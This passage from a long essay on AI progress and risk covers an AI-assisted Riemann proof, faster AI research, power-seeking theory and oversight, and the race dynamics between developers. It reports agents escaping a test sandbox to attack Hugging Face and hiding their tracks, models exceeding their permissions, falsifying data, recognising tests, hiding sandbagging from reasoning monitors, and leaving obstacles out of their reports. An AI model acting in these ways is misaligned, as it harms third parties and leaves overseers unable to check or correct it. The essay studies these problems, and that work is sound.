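The second, more famous proof is of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that a certain function, closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved this with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

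He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that an ordinary proof, printed out, would be far too long for any person to check.

The day after the announcement, the Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, checked that code and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement at length.

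A proof checker does not detect when someone has proved an easier statement under a famous name. But *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. The Lean community used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

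On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing casts no doubt on the checks.

The proof is evidence that systems built on language models can do more than rearrange what people already know. After an earlier and much smaller result from Claude, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had correctly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

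The proof is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the limits they describe should matter least in mathematics. It also doesn't show that any single copy of Claude thinks better than a great mathematician. Alpöge says his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Over six weeks, that is about 6,000 pages a day, far more than any person could write or read. Much of what people would credit to genius may have come from the quantity of work.

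### Faster research at Anthropic

AI research is a better test of the sceptics' argument because it depends on experiments. If diminishing returns and slow experiments hold AI back, AI should not be able to speed up its own development much. METR's staff had expected something like this. Their summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) says that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing amounts of computation.

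After investigating, most of them concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its training computation faster.

Epoch's index shows no such jump, apparently because it covers only released models. METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi observes that people who look only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

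How much of the acceleration comes from AI is less certain. METR's estimate is about 80%, which it calls very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and a simple model shows how it could be compatible with a mere doubling. Suppose the pace of progress depends on researchers' labour L and computation C:

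pace = L^a × C^(1−a)

If C stays the same and L rises twelvefold, the pace doubles when a is about 0.28. On this reading, computation matters much more than labour, and even very large gains in labour bring modest gains in progress, which would support the sceptics' view. Alternatively, the staff may have been exaggerating.

Exaggeration is quite likely. In early 2025, METR found in a controlled trial that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had helped. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up now, but the new data are weak evidence of how much.

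The amount of code produced is also inconclusive evidence. Anthropic's developers now produce eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. The company admits that this almost certainly overstates the true gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but he presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

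METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on everything else. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make its current pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again just before METR finished, and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

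A doubling is still much more than the sceptics' argument implies. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who is not a sceptic, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

### Whether the process can sustain itself

AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but this is not yet recursive self-improvement. METR learned that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusion in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own," though by default the pace could accelerate further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also stated that the company had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable.

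The difference matters because a single speedup can have very different sequels. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build one generation of AI and 6 months to build the next. If every later generation also takes half as long as the one before, the times add up as

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

and progress becomes explosive before the two years are over. If every later generation takes 6 months, the company is permanently twice as fast and nothing explodes. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the times lengthen again. All three companies look identical after the second generation, which is about where the evidence from Anthropic stands.

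The halving can't continue forever, because training runs and experiments take time even when no person is involved. A legal waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would also set a minimum time for each step. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

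In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and Tom Houlden estimate how far such a process could go once AI can do all AI research. They estimate that software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more efficient before it reached its limits. Even the low end is a factor of a million. They think it about 60% likely that the process would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

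Comparing AI training with human learning is a rough way to check whether software has room to improve. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old has learned everything they know with something like 10^24 FLOP. The recent training run in the table used 500 times as much. The comparison overstates human efficiency, because evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance, but it suggests that the brain learns much more efficiently than current AI.

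Hardware could also become much more efficient. A leading AI chip uses about 10^−12 joules per operation. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If an operation erases a thousand bits, chips of the present kind could become about 300,000 times more efficient before reaching that minimum.

So the laws of physics won't stop AI near human level. A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still doubt that AI will get far beyond that level, because on the trend from 2020, a millionfold gain in efficiency only halves a model's error in predicting text. The usual reply is that small reductions in error can bring large gains in ability. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, and the error fell by well under half, yet GPT-4 could pass law exams while GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page. The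 two sides disagree mostly about how much ability above the human range a further fall in error would bring, and nobody knows how to work that out.

### Observations that would favour each side

People would not learn much from another AI proof of a famous theorem, another perfect test score, or a poll in which employees feel even more productive. Both sides already expect AI to do well where a computer can check the answer.

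The sceptics' case would be much weaker if AI succeeded where feedback is slow and noisy. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If half of the AI-designed drugs that entered trials were approved, AI would be predicting what happens in the body well enough to do without many of the experiments that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unavoidable. Similarly, if AI forecast elections far more accurately than the best human teams, year after year, people would have to conclude that it was possible to surpass human forecasters by more than they had thought.

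If AI instead keeps solving mathematical problems while drug trials fail as often as before and its forecasts only match those of good teams, the sceptics will have been largely right. AI could then be collectively superhuman at every task a computer can mark and still depend on people for the rest. This would differ from the situation Cotra described, but it would be strange and possibly dangerous, since hacking is one of the tasks a computer can mark.

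The best evidence about self-improvement would be the time between generations of models at a company whose staff and computation stayed about the same. If that time kept shrinking as AI took over the contributions that METR found it could not yet make alone, that would suggest self-improvement can sustain itself. If the pace stayed at double, or fell back once AI had taken over the easy work, that would suggest AI is a useful tool with diminishing returns. Outsiders would need to see unreleased models to know which was happening, because a company can slow its releases without slowing its research. They would also need tests that were still hard enough to distinguish between models. When METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, most of the company's tests of autonomy could no longer do this, and the company relied instead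 on a survey of 16 employees.

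## What such systems would aim at, and whether people could foresee or check it

The racing-forward assumption includes the claim that AI systems will reach ambitious goals in ways humans cannot anticipate. This can mean that people know a system's goal but can't foresee how it will pursue it, or that the system is pursuing a goal nobody intended. In Cotra's story, Magma wants Alex to find unexpected ways to pursue the goals Magma intends.

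### Predicting the win but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chess to explain how a system's methods could be unforeseen. An amateur who plays a world champion can be almost certain of losing, but can't predict the champion's moves. If he could, he could choose the same moves and play as well as a champion. Yudkowsky traces the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had trouble writing about characters much cleverer than himself. Vinge argued in 1993 that people can't predict much about what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrives.

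In chess, being unable to predict a player's moves is harmless because the rules limit what the player can do and nothing outside the game is at stake. Suppose instead that a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The manager can predict that the list will get shorter but not how, and it matters a great deal to the manager whether the system schedules operations better or finds reasons to remove patients from the list.

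People can sometimes check a plan that they couldn't have thought of. If a chess engine finds a checkmate in four moves, a club player can work through the possible replies and confirm it. But if the engine gives up a pawn for an advantage that appears thirty moves later, the club player has to trust it. Unforeseen plans are therefore much less dangerous when people can check them before the system carries them out.

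An unintended goal is harder to find, because a system can do excellent work for the wrong reason. A chess player who loves winning and one who only wants the prize money will play the same moves until somebody offers them a bribe to lose, so watching their earlier games, however many, would not show which player is which.

### How training for results could favour gathering power

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that ordinary training methods could produce unintended goals, and that these goals would tend to apply over long periods, on a large scale and in unfamiliar situations.

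Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand kinds of office work, and in 700 of them the model does better if it first gets access to more files and accounts. Training rewards a skill such as filling in expense forms only when a task involves one, but it rewards getting more access in most of the tasks. The model may come to seek access even in situations that never came up in training.

Longer tasks strengthen this effect. Acquiring money or computers is often a sensible first step in a job that takes five months, but in a five-minute job it usually takes more time than it saves. A system with a broad goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do little to pursue that goal once it is off.

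The doubtful step is inferring a goal from a rewarded habit. A network might learn to request access whenever a program refuses to open a file, without planning to gain access for any further purpose. That habit might have no effect in an unfamiliar situation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give reasons to expect goals as models get better at planning, but do not show that training must produce goals.

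### What Turner's theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They asked what a system that always got as much reward as possible would do under many different choices of what to reward.

Suppose a system can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then choose among nine others. Someone writes ten different rewards on slips of paper and deals them out to the ten outcomes at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward one time in ten. The other nine times, a system that gets the most reward keeps running:

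chance that staying on is best = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

The theorems cover much more complicated cases. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a copy of every option another choice offers, plus others, it is the better choice for most ways of assigning rewards. Turner and colleagues call having more options "power". Money and computers give a system more options, and shutdown removes nearly all of them.

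The result holds only if the system is optimal, meaning it never misses a better plan, and if its world has a finite number of situations and it knows which one it is in. For the results about staying on, it must also care about distant rewards almost as much as near ones, so the γ in Cotra's formula has to be close to 1. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later replaced optimality with a weaker condition, that people could redirect the system towards other outcomes by changing its target.

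Even with the weaker condition, the theorems count possible rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. If Magma gives the highest reward for accepting shutdown, it doesn't matter that most other rewards would have favoured staying on. The theorems are a good reason to expect trouble from a system with an arbitrary goal, but they don't predict which goal training will produce. Turner has since argued against treating them as a description of the networks that companies train.

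### Whether a system wants its reward

Turner made a more general objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The training program uses reward to adjust a network, but the network won't necessarily end up aiming for reward. A child who gets a sticker every time she brushes her teeth may grow into an adult who brushes daily and has no interest in stickers.

This weakens Cotra's prediction that Alex would seize control of its own rewards. It weakens the argument of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann less, because theirs covers any goal that goes along with high reward during training. A network that does not learn to pursue reward may still learn to pursue something else that nobody chose.

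Some evidence suggests that training makes models think more about how they are graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for "metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI found that this became slightly more common during training, by an amount that varied with the type of task. But a model may think about grading without caring about grades for their own sake, as most students do when they think about what an examiner wants.

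### Failures with no goal behind them

Both the theorems and the story of Alex assume that a capable system pursues its goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail that way. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a chemical plant needs 100 litres of a solvent. If a model always orders 110, its squared error is 100, all from bias. If it instead orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average squared error is still 100, but all from variance. If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, its error would come mostly from bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

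Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering science questions, repairing real software, and answering multiple-choice questions about how an AI should behave. In most tests, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Longer than usual attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but considerably more incoherent.

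As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned where that point was faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

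Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They suggest that consistent pursuit of one goal is rare among all the ways a complicated system can behave, so developers shouldn't expect it without a lot of training. This is a good argument against assuming that intelligence automatically brings a single-minded goal, but it is less reassuring when companies deliberately train models to finish long tasks.

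Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of the error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, and a larger one has 10 and 40. The larger model has much less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence is 80%, compared with 50% for the small one.

Developers can reduce variance by combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers of o4-mini cut its variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change its bias. Averaging ten answers from the larger model in the example would reduce its variance to 4, so most of the remaining error would be bias. The researchers point out that a system acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again. It could still compare ten plans before acting on one.

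The tests also had clear targets, such as a correct answer or a working program. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would make up most of the mistakes as models improve. Magma's evaluators reward the wrong thing whenever an answer misleads them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on very difficult computer-security problems in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

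METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Before the attack, OpenAI knew the agents' goal, because it had asked them to solve the problems, but it did not expect them to break into another company. In hindsight, a system that works for a score has an obvious reason to find out how the score is calculated. OpenAI could have predicted this, but not where the agents would go to find out.

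METR's finding is much weaker evidence of a lasting goal. The agents' interest in the scoring program makes sense as part of their task, and nothing in the finding suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the agents also tried to cover their tracks. An agent with a secret long-term plan would do that, but so would one that only expected people to stop it before it finished.

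OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in its coding agents to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It regards the attack as an unusually severe result of the same tendencies. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4 and reserves 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It says its monitoring has assigned a 4 only by mistake or in tests of the monitoring itself.

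The attack also complicates the argument that failures are incoherent. Hundreds of agents kept up the attack together, even though individual agents may have made many random mistakes. Sharing messages and files may have let them correct one another's errors, much as averaging several answers reduces random error. Hägele and colleagues measured single models working alone, so their experiments can't show whether groups of agents behave more consistently.

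A goal that lasts only as long as a task becomes more worrying as tasks get longer. An agent eager to finish a two-day job may do damage for two days, but if a company gives it a year to increase sales, the same eagerness would look a lot like a lasting goal. The agent would have time to gather resources and avoid interruption, even if nobody had trained it to want power.

### Persistence and permission

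OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of similar behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

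An agent preparing a report might find that it lacks permission to open a folder. If it gives up, the user calls it lazy. If it finds a password and opens the folder anyway, it exceeds its authority. It should ask, but the user may be asleep, and an agent that asks about everything isn't much use. Training that rewards finished reports will tend to favour the agent that finds the password, unless someone notices how it got in and penalises it.

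Companies want agents that keep going when they run into obstacles, so they can't remove this behaviour just by making agents less persistent. They have to teach agents which obstacles are there on purpose. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 suggests that this is difficult even when a company tries hard, though it also shows OpenAI could detect the problem before release.

### A better record in most tests

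OpenAI had reported much better results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. One test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, gave models some of the hardest problems from the same set and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. A well-behaved model would leave that target alone, even if it kept failing at the assigned problem.

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first five results come from OpenAI's tests, and the last is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

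| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

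OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of coding agents and simulated how each model would have continued them. It recorded 73 serious violations for Sol and 34 for Astra. In one case, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages.

AISI's result is the exception. Its researchers gave Astra difficult security problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often considered whether an action was within its scope, then went ahead anyway. It frequently asked for permission and sometimes continued after receiving only an automatic reply.

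According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This fits OpenAI's explanation that its models read their permissions too generously, because a system with a secret goal would have less reason to obey a clearer rule. But people can only rule out the methods they think of, so a model that needs explicit prohibitions is still dangerous when its methods are hard to foresee.

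### Models that recognise a test

Astra may have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them. In the simulation based on employees' past tasks, the possibility of a test came up in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI compared only the cases where it came up in neither model's reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. That is good evidence of a real improvement, unless Astra also recognises tests without writing it down.

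Apollo Research, which had three days to examine Astra, was more cautious. In its simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it was set to reason for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that, with such high rates of awareness and so little time, the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

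AISI's test has the opposite problem. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and if it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated before they acted outside their scope. A model that behaves well only when it believes the situation is real could still cause harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulation.

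### Whether a weaker overseer is enough

If tests can't establish what a system aims at, people need to supervise its work. OpenAI studied an early version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody had a superhuman system to supervise, so the researchers used a small model in place of human supervisors and trained a larger model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes.

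They measured how much of the difference between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could reach 90% by learning from correct answers, a strong model that scores 75% after learning from the weak one has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training formula that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80% of the gap.

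A strong model can learn what a weak supervisor means without copying all of its mistakes. But the strong models did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. The researchers also had correct answers to compare with, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. Those people would not know whether they had recovered 80% of the gap or 20%.

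In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues treated supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They rated models with Elo scores, as in chess, and studied four games, including a debate and a search for deliberate flaws in code. They also considered chains of supervision, in which people check a slightly stronger system, which then checks a still stronger one.

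Splitting supervision into a chain of smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more places to fail. Suppose direct supervision works 40% of the time. A chain of five steps that each work 95% of the time is better, because all five succeed 77% of the time. If each step works only 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 33% of the time, and direct supervision is better.

When the supervised system was 400 Elo points above its overseer in general ability, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate but only 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in finding flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems. These are games between existing models, and real overseers can limit what a system has access to, examine its internal workings and replay what it did. But the results suggest that the ability to supervise doesn't automatically keep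 up with the ability to evade supervision.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Companies currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A second model can read this text and flag a plan to cheat. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the work would have been much harder without such text, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

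This source of evidence is getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra writes less, and what it writes is less likely to contain incriminating information. It also has more control over its chain of thought. When OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can do this might also be able to alter its reasoning to mislead a monitor.

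OpenAI tested whether monitors could detect misbehavior by instructing models to misbehave. In one test, it told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. After OpenAI mentioned to Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor missed some successful attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

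Astra was also better than Sol at concealing "sandbagging", or doing badly on a test on purpose. When OpenAI told the two models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Seeing the models' actions helps much less here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest one. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

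Sandbagging, in which a system hides what it can do, threatens any plan to stop at a chosen level of ability because developers can't reliably measure that level. So far, Astra has concealed sandbagging only when OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI has no evidence that Astra would do so on its own.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so if a harmful task requires written reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of seeing it. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing anything. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about ten times longer. As that length grows, fewer harmful tasks will require written reasoning.

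OpenAI has added other protections, such as monitors that read a network's internal activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through its new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. But OpenAI already understood this attack, and the recorded agents could not react to the new monitors.

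OpenAI also limits what its models can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This protects people even if they are wrong about a model's goals, as long as the restrictions work. Limiting access is harder after release, when customers pay for agents that can use the internet and their accounts.

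### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that could also see its actions still caught the particular attempts at sabotage and escape that OpenAI tested.

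GPT-6.2 was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "blocker deception". Poor reporting was one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently judged the problem in GPT-6.2 to be acceptably small. In September, OpenAI had promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations.

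thezvi argues that equal scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising them. He also points to tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's own tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra and even a slight decline in places, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. The groups may simply have tested different skills, which would be a more ordinary explanation. If the model did hold back, the scores would understate what it can do, and a company relying on them could pass a capability threshold without knowing it.

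## Whether anyone could stop, and at what line

A company might also cross a threshold on purpose because it expects a rival to get there first. Whether that expectation makes stopping pointless depends largely on how dangerous the companies think the race is. A simple game-theory model shows the level of perceived danger at which the answer changes.

### A game with two developers

Two developers each decide whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 6 from the AI they already have. Otherwise, somebody builds something more powerful. Winning is then worth 10 and losing 2, but a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A developer that races alone is sure to win. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages out at 6. The expected payoffs are

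racing alone: 10 × (1 − r₁)

being left behind: 2 × (1 − r₁)

both racing: 6 × (1 − r₂)

where r₁ is the risk of catastrophe when one developer races and r₂ is the higher risk when both do and each has to hurry.

| Risk if one races / both race | Both stop | Racing alone | Being left behind | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% / 60% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 |

At the lower risks, a developer gets 2 more by racing than by stopping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 3.6 each, although they would get 6 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risks, a developer does best by doing the same as its rival, which is a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when r₁ passes 40%. At that point, racing while the rival stops gives a 60% chance of getting 10, which is worth the same as the certain 6 from stopping.

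The numbers in this game are invented, but they help explain how people can sincerely fear a technology and build it anyway. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. With a 25% risk, racing alone would score 7.5, still more than 6.

Even when the risk is high enough for a trust dilemma, each developer needs some confidence that the other will stop, though it needs less when the race looks more dangerous. At risks of 50% and 60%, stopping is the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to stop. At 70% and 80%, a 17% chance is enough.

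They also have to agree about the danger. If one developer believes the lower risk estimates and the other believes the higher ones, the first will race whatever the other does. If the second knows this, it will race too, despite being more worried, because racing then gets it 2.4 and stopping gets it 1.

Outsiders can change the payoffs by penalizing racing. At the lower risks, a penalty of more than 2 makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be more than 4. A law or treaty could therefore work even if the developers never trusted each other, provided someone could detect and punish racing.

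Real developers also choose how carefully to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of skill and decides how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. The danger can grow when there are more teams, or when each team is more strongly opposed to another team winning.

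The risk also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. A leader that knows it is only slightly ahead can take few safety precautions without losing its lead. This weakens the case for companies publishing their progress, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Companies that wanted to agree on a limit would need the same information to check that everyone was keeping to it.

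### Whether countries face the same game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that countries competing for superintelligence are in a trust dilemma. They were responding to proposals for an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a project assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and ask what else it implies.

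If a rival believed this, it would see the American project as a threat to its survival. It might steal the research and keep up, in which case the United States would gain little by racing. If security was too tight for that, the rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

Losing control of the system would also be disastrous, since the system is assumed to be capable of defeating a superpower. A decisive lead probably requires a very fast jump in ability, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the result. Even if the system were kept under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

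Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. The developers in the earlier game needed 58%, mainly because they lost far less by racing alone. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on governments agreeing that even winning the race would be nearly worthless.

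A government that took the danger seriously might still race. In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the technology were no safer.

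Some governments don't expect superintelligence to be a weapon, and value AI mostly for economic growth. Katzke and Futerman answer that if AI brings only gradual advantages, other countries can catch up later, so there is less reason to rush. This argument is fair for governments but weaker for companies, which can lose their customers and investors in a year.

### Training computation, test scores and task length

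Developers who agree to stop still have to decide where. A useful limit has to give a warning before a dangerous system exists, mean the same thing at every company, and be hard to evade.

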